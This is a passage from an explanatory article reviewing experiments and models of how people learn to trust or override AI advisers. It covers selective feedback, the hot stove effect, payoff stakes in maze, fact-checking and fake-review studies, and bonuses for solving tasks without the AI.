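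People would have more reason for caution if the payoffs were unequal. Dhuliawala and colleagues left such payoffs to later research, but gave the example of a radiologist, for whom missing a tumour is far worse than a false alarm.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths or only about trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so participants had only partly learned where the AI failed.

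### What an override hides

For every question, participants in the betting game found out whether the AI was right, even when they had bet against it. In many jobs, feedback is selective, meaning that people learn whether the adviser was right only if they make a particular choice. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn whether the patient had cancer.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models the problem mathematically. A decision-maker supervises a machine without knowing whether it is the better or the worse of two possible types. In each case, the person combines their own assessment with the machine's and acts if the chance that action is needed is high enough. If they act, they find out whether action was needed and update their belief about the machine using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given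 new evidence. If they don't act, their belief stays the same.

An override can therefore either reveal or hide whether the machine was right. If a doctor takes a biopsy against the machine's advice, the result shows who was right. If the doctor skips the biopsy, nobody finds out, whether the machine recommended it or advised against it.

For example, suppose that 20% of patients have cancer. The doctor's own judgement is right 85% of the time, and the machine is right 90% of the time if it is the better type and 80% if it is the worse type. These accuracy rates are the same for patients with and without cancer, and the doctor's and machine's errors are independent. Missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, so the doctor does a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. The doctor should then follow the machine if it is more likely than not to be the better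 type, and otherwise rely on their own judgement.

Suppose the machine is the better type and the doctor starts by following it. Out of 100 patients, it correctly recommends a biopsy for 18 and wrongly recommends one for 8. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds that it is the better type by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each unnecessary biopsy halves them, because the better type makes half as many such mistakes. Together, these 26 outcomes reduce the odds to about a thirtieth of their starting value. If the doctor also saw the outcomes of the other 74 patients, including 72 for whom the machine correctly advised against a biopsy, the odds would instead rise to about 39 times their starting value.

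The doctor eventually stops trusting the machine and goes back to their own judgement. They now take biopsies from about 29 in every 100 patients and can compare each result with what the machine recommended. This time, correct advice against a biopsy counts in the machine's favour. The odds that the machine is the better type roughly triple with every 100 patients until the doctor starts to follow it again, and in the model this cycle never ends.

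The opposite mistake, believing that the worse machine is the better one, can be permanent. If 70% of patients needed treatment, the worse machine would recommend it correctly for 56 out of 100 patients and unnecessarily for 6. A doctor who followed its advice would raise their estimate of the odds that it was the better type about 11-fold, because they would not learn of the 14 cases it missed. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under such conditions the decision-maker may become certain of the mistaken belief.

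These failures depend on the decision-maker learning nothing from cases without a verified outcome. In the biopsy example, the better machine recommends a biopsy for 26% of patients and the worse one for 32%. A doctor who knew this could treat each recommendation against a biopsy as slight evidence that the machine was the better type, even without seeing the outcome. Over 100 patients, the odds of that would then rise about 17-fold instead of falling. But the doctor would need to know how common the disease was and how often each type of machine made each kind of error.

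*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, concludes that people who regularly override an algorithm don't necessarily dislike algorithms. Their work may prevent them from finding out that the algorithm makes better decisions than they do.

### The hot stove effect

Selective feedback does particular damage when someone's first experiences are bad. People who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but those who underestimate it avoid it and never find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

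*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a possible example from a study of an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. One pilot thought that pilots would probably switch the system off after it made a single mistake, and they would then have no chance to see it work.

The payoff table determines how easily this happens. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, and a new user learns whether a recommendation was right only by following it. The user starts with a Beta(5,1) belief, equivalent to a record of five right recommendations and one wrong one, so the estimated reliability is 5/6, or 0.83. If the user follows the first recommendation and it is wrong, the record becomes five right and two wrong, and the estimate falls to 5/7, or 0.71.

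Suppose also that the user is short-sighted and chooses whichever option has the higher expected value now, ignoring what they might learn. At +4/−16, with a safe option worth zero, the break-even reliability is 0.80. The user therefore stops following the adviser and never finds out how good it is, which costs them an average of 2 cents on every later decision. At +10/−10, the break-even reliability is 0.50, so the user continues, and later successes raise the estimate towards 0.90.

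At +4/−16, a user stops following the adviser after any error in the first three recommendations, which happens 27% of the time. Other users stop later, after several errors close together. In total, about 38% eventually abandon an adviser that would have earned them money. With the same adviser and starting belief, a user at +10/−10 stops only after seeing five more wrong recommendations than right ones, and the chance of that ever happening is about 1 in 59,000.

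*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* notes that earlier studies found people react more strongly to failures than to successes. The example also shows why this might be reasonable. A wrong first recommendation lowers the estimate by 12 percentage points, while a right one would raise it by only 2, because the user already expected the adviser to be right.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that people partly forgave errors that did no harm. This is harder to justify, because a wrong recommendation is equally good evidence of unreliability whether it costs 10 cents or 16. In principle, a heavier penalty should raise how reliable an adviser must be to be worth following, without changing how reliable people think it is. If people also lower their estimate of its reliability more after a costly error, a heavier penalty gives them two reasons to stop following the adviser.

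### When it pays to keep exploring

A user who values information would give the adviser a longer trial. After the early error, the estimate is 0.71, so following the next recommendation at +4/−16 loses an expected 1.7 cents. But two errors in seven is a very small record, and if the adviser turns out to be good, knowing that can benefit the user in every later decision.

Suppose 99 decisions remain. The user follows the next ten recommendations regardless, then continues only if the adviser's estimated accuracy is at least 0.80, which allows at most one further error. Given the user's beliefs at the start, the trial has an expected cost of about 17 cents. The chance of discovering a good adviser is worth about 26 cents over the remaining 89 decisions, so the trial is worthwhile. Because the adviser is actually right 90% of the time, 74% of users who run the trial will keep following the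 adviser. If only 50 decisions remained, the same trial would cost more than it was worth.

Exploring for longer reduces the hot stove effect but doesn't remove it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect can occur even if people never completely avoid an option. In his example, learners try an option twice without knowing that its true average payoff is zero. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, they try it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A good start therefore makes up two of their 12 observations, while a bad start makes up two of three. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the learners' average estimate is −0.14, and 59% of them end up with an estimate below zero. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

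These learners simply average what they have seen. A learner who uses Bayes' rule gives less weight to a small sample, which removes the bias on average. But Denrell proves that if payoffs and starting beliefs follow normal distributions, most such learners still end up with a lower estimate than they started with, balanced by a minority whose estimates are much higher. Even among people who process evidence perfectly, most can therefore become more pessimistic about an adviser that is as good as they first expected.

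Showing people the outcomes of advice they rejected lets them learn how good the advice is without risking following it. The user in the example would then start following the advice again after seeing it be right three times in a row.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) found that trust can recover from a costly early error when people see every outcome. The 87 participants forecast the water level of a river to decide how high to stack sandbags. They all received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Each centimetre of error cost 50 tokens, whether the forecast was too high or too low. In the first of ten rounds, participants who followed the advice lost 30% of their starting tokens, but after that the advice was good.

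The researchers found no clear evidence that the early error put people off the algorithm more than the human expert. Over later rounds, participants' use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. Participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped them recognise the bad forecast as unusual. The result is consistent with the betting game, where one confidently wrong answer had no clear effect but five had a lasting one.

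### Rare and expensive errors

The hot stove effect predicts that people will trust an adviser too little if it fails early, while research on rare events suggests that they may trust an adviser too much if its failures are rare but severe. In experiments by Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), people who learned the odds from experience acted as if rare events were less likely than they were. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

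*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between two buttons 100 times without knowing the odds. One button always paid zero. The other gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.1 points, but people chose it 71% of the time. The payoffs are the same as in a choice between a safe option and an adviser that is right 90% of the time but would need to be right 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, to break even.

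A general taste for risk doesn't explain this. In a mirror-image task, the gamble lost 1 point 90% of the time and gained 10 points otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. People chose it only 28% of the time. In both tasks, they usually chose the option that did better in 90% of rounds. They also saw what the other option would have paid, so avoiding the gamble didn't keep them from learning its payoffs. However, the worse option earned only 0.1 points less per round on average, so they had little incentive to choose well.

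Losses affected behaviour only briefly. After gambling and losing 10 points, people switched to the safe option 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a gain. But three rounds after a loss, they were more likely to gamble than at any other point in the 20 rounds following it.

Even someone who weighs their experience correctly may have too little of it to judge an adviser. If an adviser is right 98% of the time, and following it earns 1 cent when it is right and loses 60 cents when it is wrong, users who follow it lose an average of 0.22 cents per decision. But about 67% of them would see only gains in their first 20 decisions.

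With selective feedback, the same adviser can produce both too much trust and too little. Users who see an early error may stop following the adviser and remain too pessimistic about it, while users who see no early error may keep following it and become too optimistic. Average trust could then look well calibrated even if hardly anyone's estimate was accurate. Telling people the adviser's overall reliability, as in the assembly-line game, should reduce both overtrust and undertrust.

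*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests that something like the description–experience gap may affect how people see current AI systems. Participants considered ways an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, might fail. They rated failures they had experienced as less severe than failures they only considered plausible, and were more willing to delegate in future. But experience may not have caused the difference, because people may have been more likely to experience mild failures than disastrous ones, and those who had a disastrous experience may have stopped using agents.

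### Suspected mistakes without feedback

People sometimes think an AI has made a mistake but never find out whether it did. A July 2026 experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, can be used to study how they react. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice. The researchers showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI then recommended "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Their chance of winning a $6 bonus depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen estimate, so honest reporting was the best strategy. Participants never learned the true ages during the task.

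Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time. They made the largest revisions when the AI contradicted an estimate they had been almost certain about. When they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. When they had leaned only slightly towards "under 21", their average estimate rose by about 8 percentage points.

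Bayes' rule implies roughly the opposite pattern. If the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, a recommendation of "over 21" should raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, but an estimate of 45% to about 69%. Participants therefore gave the AI too much weight when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure. Telling half of them the AI's accuracy made little difference. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants' estimates favoured the correct age group 62% of the time before its advice and 66% afterwards.

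Kovach and colleagues examined whether people used the AI less after it appeared to make a mistake. They looked at the 3,122 cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's near-certain estimate and the participant changed that estimate by no more than five percentage points. On the next photograph, participants revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases.

Most of this difference came from the way the researchers identified these events. People who rarely revise their estimates are more likely to ignore the AI's advice both on one photograph and on the next. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the round, the recommendation and the participant's initial estimate, an apparent mistake made a revision on the next photograph only 0.7 percentage points less likely, which could easily be due to chance. The average movement towards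 the AI's recommendation also fell by 0.7 percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect.

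## Raising the stakes without changing the odds: mazes, fact-checking and fake reviews

When more money depends on the answer, people can become more careful about advice without learning anything new about the adviser. An experimenter can raise the stakes by increasing the penalty relative to the reward or by multiplying both by the same factor.

Multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same factor doesn't change how reliable the AI must be to break even against a safe option worth zero. But when the alternative is one's own judgement, the effort saved by following the AI matters less relative to the larger payoffs. The table below uses the earlier example of a person who is right 90% of the time and puts 2 cents' worth of effort into each task.

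| Reward and penalty (cents) | Gap between right and wrong (cents) | Break-even against a safe option | Break-even against own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| +4 / −16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +40 / −160 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| +10 / −10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At +1/−4, someone who has to give an answer should accept advice that is right just over half the time, because 2 cents of work is a lot when only 5 cents are at stake. At +40/−160, the same work is trivial next to the 200 cents at stake, so the adviser has to be almost as accurate as the person. Switching from +4/−16 to +10/−10 keeps 20 cents at stake, so it leaves the required accuracy unchanged and moves only the safe-option threshold.

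Scale matters if the safe option pays a fixed sum. If declining always pays 2 cents, the break-even reliability falls from 0.90 at +4/−16 to 0.81 at +40/−160.

People can also check a recommendation instead of simply accepting it or doing the whole task themselves. If checking raises the chance of a right final answer by Δ, it is worth Δ × (*G* + *L*), and a person should check when that is worth more to them than the effort it takes. Higher stakes therefore give sensible people more reason to check, unless checking can't improve the answer, in which case even multiplying the payoffs by 50 makes no difference.

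### Why people accept wrong answers

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, and not only a result of the cognitive biases or misplaced trust that researchers have often blamed. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and accept the AI's answer when engaging isn't worth it. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

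The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants recruited on the website Prolific saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. They first practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether their answer was right. In the main part of the experiment they got no feedback. The researchers never stated the AI's accuracy, to keep differences in trust from affecting the results.

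Making the task or the checking easier could greatly reduce overreliance. With no explanation, people accepted far more wrong exits on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but had no clear effect on small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than highlights and didn't help. The 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall never accepted a wrong exit.

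The researchers also estimated what this effort was worth in money. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for less. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (1.9 cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This figure is rough because, under the rule printed in the paper, the offers don't steadily approach a person's true price. Someone who always chose the explanation would be offered 50 credits, then 25, then 37.5.

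These results may not apply to other kinds of explanation. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, found the opposite pattern, with explanations reducing overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Those explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the AI. Anyone can see that a maze path through a wall is wrong, but a list of influential features may help only people who already know enough to judge it.

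### One cent or fifty cents per maze

To test the effect of money, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Half the people saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. Everyone earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Wrong answers carried no penalty.

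The high rate gave people a much stronger reason to check the AI's suggestions. Suppose a participant expected the AI to be right 80% of the time, as it was in practice, and could always solve the maze with enough work. Solving the maze instead of accepting the suggestion would be worth an average of 0.2 cents at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate. The basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, so participants earned 0.2 cents in about 0.6 seconds and 10 cents in about 30 seconds.

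People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a maze was worth 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. The paper doesn't name the unit, but the numbers are consistent with log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They can't be percentage points, because some intervals elsewhere in the paper extend above 150. Log-odds estimates become very large when one group never makes a mistake, as happened with the blue paths.

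The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of not doing so. A difference of 0.93 in log-odds means that these odds were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. The paper charts overreliance in each condition, but its text and tables give no percentages, and the same difference in odds can mean quite different changes in percentage points:

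| If overreliance at 1 cent was | At 50 cents it would be | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 5–14% |
| 50% | 28% | 19–40% |
| 80% | 61% | 48–73% |

Highlighting the path, which made errors easier to see, reduced overreliance more than paying people 50 times as much. It cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit about 12-fold, with an interval from roughly 6 to 29.

Participants got no new evidence about the AI's accuracy during the main part of the experiment, so the money probably made them more careful about following its suggestions without changing how much they trusted it. The analysis covers only mazes where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether they also rejected more of its correct suggestions.

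The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so the higher rate may have made people more careful, or the 1-cent rate may have made them less careful, particularly if they had just been earning 50 cents a maze. The researchers had each person experience both rates because people judge sums of money relative to a reference point. This makes an effect easier to detect, but people who know only one rate may behave differently.

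Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that bonuses might not work in the real world but were a useful proxy for other benefits, such as satisfaction or a more engaging task. This is plausible, but the effects may depend heavily on the task. The researchers first tried to study task difficulty with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early because the effects seemed small. Many participants had skimmed the passages for the answer.

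### A bonus for fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a bonus on a task much closer to real work. They study how AI can help people supervise other AI systems. Participants did online research to judge whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Some worked alone, while others saw material from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, and it judged 60.5% of them correctly.

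People in some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. Unlike in the maze experiment, no one worked both with and without the bonus.

The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy. People working alone scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected evidence scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% without the bonus and slightly less with it.

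Overreliance also persisted. Jain and colleagues measured it on sentences the fact-checker got wrong, comparing people who had help with people who worked alone. Without a bonus, seeing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts cut the odds of a right answer to a little under half. With a bonus, it cut them to about a third. People who saw only search results and evidence did about as well as those working alone, with or without a bonus. As with the mazes, the information people saw made more difference than the reward.

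The bonus may have helped on harder sentences. Among people working alone, accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong was 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it. These people never saw the fact-checker's answers, so the improvement wasn't a reduction in overreliance. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and the researchers made many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The overall figures imply accuracy on the remaining sentences fell by about a percentage point.

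The groups with both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than the groups they were compared with. This makes the comparison less reliable, but it probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Participants in this pool tended to get better with practice (in a later round, people working alone got 74.1% of the same sentences right), so a later start would be more likely to make the bonus look effective. The two groups working alone took part at the same time, and the bonus made no significant difference there either.

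People did take longer over each sentence when offered the money. Perhaps the extra time didn't help because the information they needed was hard to find or interpret. But the bonus rules also gave them a reason to slow down without becoming more accurate. Someone who is right 70% of the time and completes 14 ratings, about the average for an hour, has a 16% chance of getting at least 80% right. Improving to 75% accuracy would raise that chance to 28%. Stopping after six ratings would raise it to 42% even if accuracy stayed at 70%, because scores vary more by chance in a small sample.

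### Losing a bonus over fake reviews

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tried to create pressure by threatening people with losses. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. They made an initial judgement, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final judgement. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, but didn't tell participants how accurate it was or whether their own answers were right.

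One group received fixed pay. The other started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for every mistake. On half the reviews, a mistake cost 10 cents of a potential $1, and on the other half it cost 80 cents of a potential $2. The researchers eventually gave everyone the same $5 bonus.

The first experiment included 85 people. When the stakes were high, people on performance pay who had initially been wrong were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to correct advice. The two groups resisted wrong advice about equally well. When the stakes were low, people on performance pay used good advice no more than those on fixed pay and were worse at resisting bad advice. Compared with fixed pay, then, high stakes reduced underreliance, although Haduong and Smith describe the result partly as a reduction in overreliance. In the maze experiment, people instead accepted less wrong advice.

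The effects were also tiny. For the use of good advice, the difference between high stakes and fixed pay was 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that if you picked one result at random from each condition, the high-stakes result would be better 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be worse. The reported *p*-value of 0.008 is far too low for such a small difference among 85 people, so the test presumably counted each decision as a separate observation. This exaggerates the certainty, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

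A separate analysis with one score per person found at most a weak effect on the use of good advice. The scores are hard to interpret. A score of 1 for resisting bad advice would mean always keeping a correct initial judgement, and the average was below 0.10, even though participants kept about 84% or more of their initial judgements overall.

Performance pay didn't make people better at the task. Final accuracy was 48% on fixed pay and 49% on performance pay, about the same as guessing. People spent slightly longer considering the advice on performance pay, 69 seconds compared with 63, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers rejected about 75% of submissions, mostly for inattention or for using AI to answer written questions, so the results come from an unusually attentive minority.

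The high-stakes payment rule probably created less pressure than its large penalties would suggest. Three mistakes wiped out the $2 high-stakes bonus, so later mistakes cost nothing. Someone guessing on eight reviews would keep an average of 9 cents of that bonus, compared with 60 cents of the $1 low-stakes bonus. Raising their accuracy from 50% to 60% would earn them 14 cents more at high stakes and 8 cents more at low stakes. Their incentive to improve was therefore less than twice as large at high stakes, although each mistake nominally cost eight times as much. Participants who overestimated their accuracy would have felt a greater difference.

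Participants also made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. After making that effort, someone trying to maximise earnings should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right, whatever the stakes. More money could help only by making people read more carefully or think again, and there is little sign that this improved their judgement.

A second experiment, with 76 people, explained the AI's predictions by highlighting words that had influenced them. High stakes no longer significantly increased the use of good advice. At low stakes, people on performance pay were again worse at resisting bad advice than those on fixed pay. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too persuasive. Some highlighted words meant little, such as "is", which was marked as a sign of a genuine review. But when the researchers analysed both experiments together, explanations had no significant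 effect on how people used advice, so the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

### When higher stakes help

The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Mazes | Fact-checking | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Bonus equal to hourly pay for 80% accuracy | 10 or 80 cents lost per mistake |
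| Who experienced each level of stakes | The same people | Different people | The same people for high and low stakes, different people for fixed pay |
| People's accuracy | 84% alone, in pilot tests on mazes of all sizes | 67% alone | 48–49% after seeing advice |
| Effect of higher stakes | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | No clear change in accuracy or overreliance | Slightly more good advice accepted, no change in accuracy |

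The size of the bonus is probably not the main reason. At 50 cents each, the mazes in the high-paying half of the experiment were worth about $4 in total, as much as the basic pay. The fact-checking bonus could also double a person's pay. But each correct maze earned money directly, while an extra correct fact-check raised someone's pay only if it took them over the 80% mark.

A better explanation is that money can motivate people to try harder, and effort was much more useful in the maze experiment. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone patient enough can find the exit. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent more time but didn't become clearly more accurate. In the hotel review experiment, they did no better than chance at spotting fakes, so they may have had no useful clues to look for. Calling all three tasks "hard" obscures this difference in how much effort helped.

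The contrast between high and low pay probably contributed too. People who know that some items pay more can save their effort for those. When Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus for correct independent work on some items, the same participants relied on the AI for 10% of those items and 45% of the others. Haduong and Smith's low-stakes result may be another example, since people resisted bad advice less well on the lower-paying reviews than people on fixed pay did. Experiments that show everyone both pay rates may therefore overestimate the benefit of raising the stakes for every decision.

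Stakes can also affect whether people seek advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants requested AI advice less often when playing for money.

To test these explanations, researchers would need to give different people different stakes and separately vary how much work a task takes and how much that work improves the answer. If people respond to how much the work helps, a larger bonus should reduce overreliance on AI for a long but solvable maze and have no effect for a review that people can't judge.

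None of the three experiments both changed the ratio of penalty to reward and let people decline to answer without penalty. Doing both could reduce reliance on the AI even when checking is useless. Someone who can't distinguish real reviews from fake ones, but believes the AI is right 70% of the time, should follow it at +10/−10 and decline to answer at +4/−16.

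## Paying people to solve the task themselves

Larger rewards for right answers give people more reason to work carefully, but they pay the same whether someone copied the answer from the AI or worked it out. To offset this incentive to accept the AI's answers, Holstein and colleagues proposed an extra bonus for people who solve a task themselves and get it right. In a test with 180 people, the bonus made them much less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, but it is far from clear that it improved their decisions.

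### How large the bonus should be

The bonus, θ, adds one term to the earlier comparison between accepting advice and solving the task.

| Choice | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | *G* | −*L* |
| Solve the task oneself | *G* − λ + θ | −*L* − λ |

A person who is right with probability *q* collects the bonus with that probability, so solving is now worth *q*(*G* + *L*) − *L* − λ + θ*q*. Accepting is still worth *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*. The person should therefore accept when

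*p* ≥ *q* + (θ*q* − λ) / (*G* + *L*).

Without a bonus, the effort of solving the task lowers this threshold below the person's own accuracy. A bonus of θ = λ/*q* raises the threshold to match that accuracy, because the expected bonus, θ*q*, then exactly offsets the effort, λ. With this bonus, the person does best by choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's.

The person in the earlier examples is right 90% of the time and puts 2 cents' worth of effort into each task at +4/−16. The right bonus for this person is 2/0.9, or about 2.2 cents, which raises the threshold for accepting the AI's advice from 0.80 to 0.90. Solving the task is worth nothing without the bonus and 2 cents with it. If the AI is right 82% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.4 cents, so with the bonus the person solves the task instead. If the AI is right 92% of the time, accepting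 is worth 2.4 cents, so the person still accepts.

A bonus that is too large creates the opposite problem. At 4.4 cents, twice the right amount, the threshold reaches 1. Above that, the person earns more by solving the task than by accepting advice, even from an AI that is never wrong.

Bansal and colleagues count effort as a loss to the team of person and AI. By that measure, the worker is right to accept the 82%-accurate adviser's answers, and there is no distortion to remove. The bonus makes sense when mistakes hurt the employer or the public more than they hurt the worker. If a right answer is worth $2 more to the employer than a wrong one, the person's extra eight percentage points of accuracy are worth 16 cents per answer, well above the 2 cents paid for them.

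### Thirty distorted photographs

Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 photographs into 16 categories. Visual noise made some of the photographs hard to recognise. For each one, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, shown as one of four levels from "very low" to "very high". They could accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves on a second screen.

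Holstein and colleagues chose 30 photographs so that the AI and people would do well on different ones. On ten, the AI was right and people who had labelled the images for an earlier dataset had mostly struggled. On another ten, the AI was wrong and those people had done well. Of the remaining ten, both got five right and five wrong. The AI and an unaided person would therefore each score about 50%, while someone who always knew which of them to believe could score 25 out of 30, or 83%.

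Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, with 60 people in each group:

- **No bonus:** 6 pence for every correct answer.
- **Flat bonus:** 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving an image on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

All three schemes paid at most £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part. Wrong answers earned nothing but carried no deduction, although the model includes a penalty. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to a bonus when mistakes cost them money.

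The researchers couldn't observe effort, so they didn't set the bonuses at λ/*q*. For the flat bonus, they assumed that solving an image took 20 seconds, which would leave time for only 15. They set the bonus so that solving 15 images would pay the same as accepting all 30 suggestions. For the targeted bonus, they divided what remained of the £1.80 among the 15 low-confidence images.

Participants could also earn the bonus with less effort by choosing to solve an image and then copying the AI's suggestion. They had already seen the suggestion when they made that choice, and a correct answer earned the bonus even if it matched the suggestion. The table shows expected earnings under the researchers' assumptions, supposing also that someone who copies can finish all 30 images.

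| Strategy | No bonus (pence) | Flat bonus (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all 30 suggestions | 90 | 45 |
| Solve 15 images independently | 45 | 45 |
| Choose "solve" and copy all 30 suggestions | 90 | 90 |

As intended, the flat bonus made solving the task honestly and simply accepting the AI's advice equally attractive. But copying the AI's advice into the "solve" screen paid twice as much as either.

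### What the bonuses changed

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted suggestions but barely changed their accuracy. People offered the targeted bonus were the most accurate, but they completed fewer images. As a result, they produced the least correct work in five minutes, about 15.4 correct answers per person (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the flat bonus.

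People on the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload. Holstein and colleagues estimate that the higher workload explains about a quarter of the drop in completed images, but the interval around that estimate runs from below zero to more than 200%. The drop relative to the group without a bonus could also be due to chance.

The results for different kinds of image show where people stopped accepting advice.

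| Images | Measure | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger | Suggestions accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Answers correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People stronger | Suggestions accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Answers correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Equally strong | Suggestions accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Answers correct | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

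People without a bonus were already fairly selective. They accepted 73% of suggestions when the AI was stronger and only 22% when they were stronger themselves, a difference of 51 percentage points. The difference was 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the flat one, so the bonuses made acceptance a poorer guide to whether the AI was right. Overreliance, or accepting advice when one's own judgement is better, could fall by at most 22 points, and the bonuses reduced it by 7 and 9 points. Images where people were stronger than the AI accounted for only about a twelfth of the total drop in acceptance under the flat bonus and a fifth under the targeted one.

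The model also fails to predict how often people accepted the AI's suggestions on images that carried no bonus in the targeted scheme. Since the reward for a right answer had fallen from 6 pence to 3, effort should have mattered more and people should have accepted more suggestions. They accepted 45%, a smaller share than the group without a bonus accepted across all images, even though the AI was more confident on these images. Perhaps people who had got used to solving images for a bonus kept solving them when there was none.

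### Copying the AI's answer to collect the bonus

Accuracy rose on images where the AI was stronger, even though people accepted far fewer of its correct suggestions. This is probably because many people who chose to solve the image themselves used the AI's suggestion anyway. Without a bonus, people who chose to solve one of these images got it right roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 77% with the flat bonus and about 73% with the targeted one. These are rough figures calculated from the averages in the table, but a bonus of a few pence is unlikely to have made people more than twice as good at recognising blurred photographs.

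Holstein and colleagues counted how often people chose "solve" and then gave the AI's answer. The rate was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. (The main text of an earlier version gives 38%, 27% and 17%.) Copying was less attractive with the targeted bonus, which was paid only when the AI's confidence was low and its answer was more likely to be wrong.

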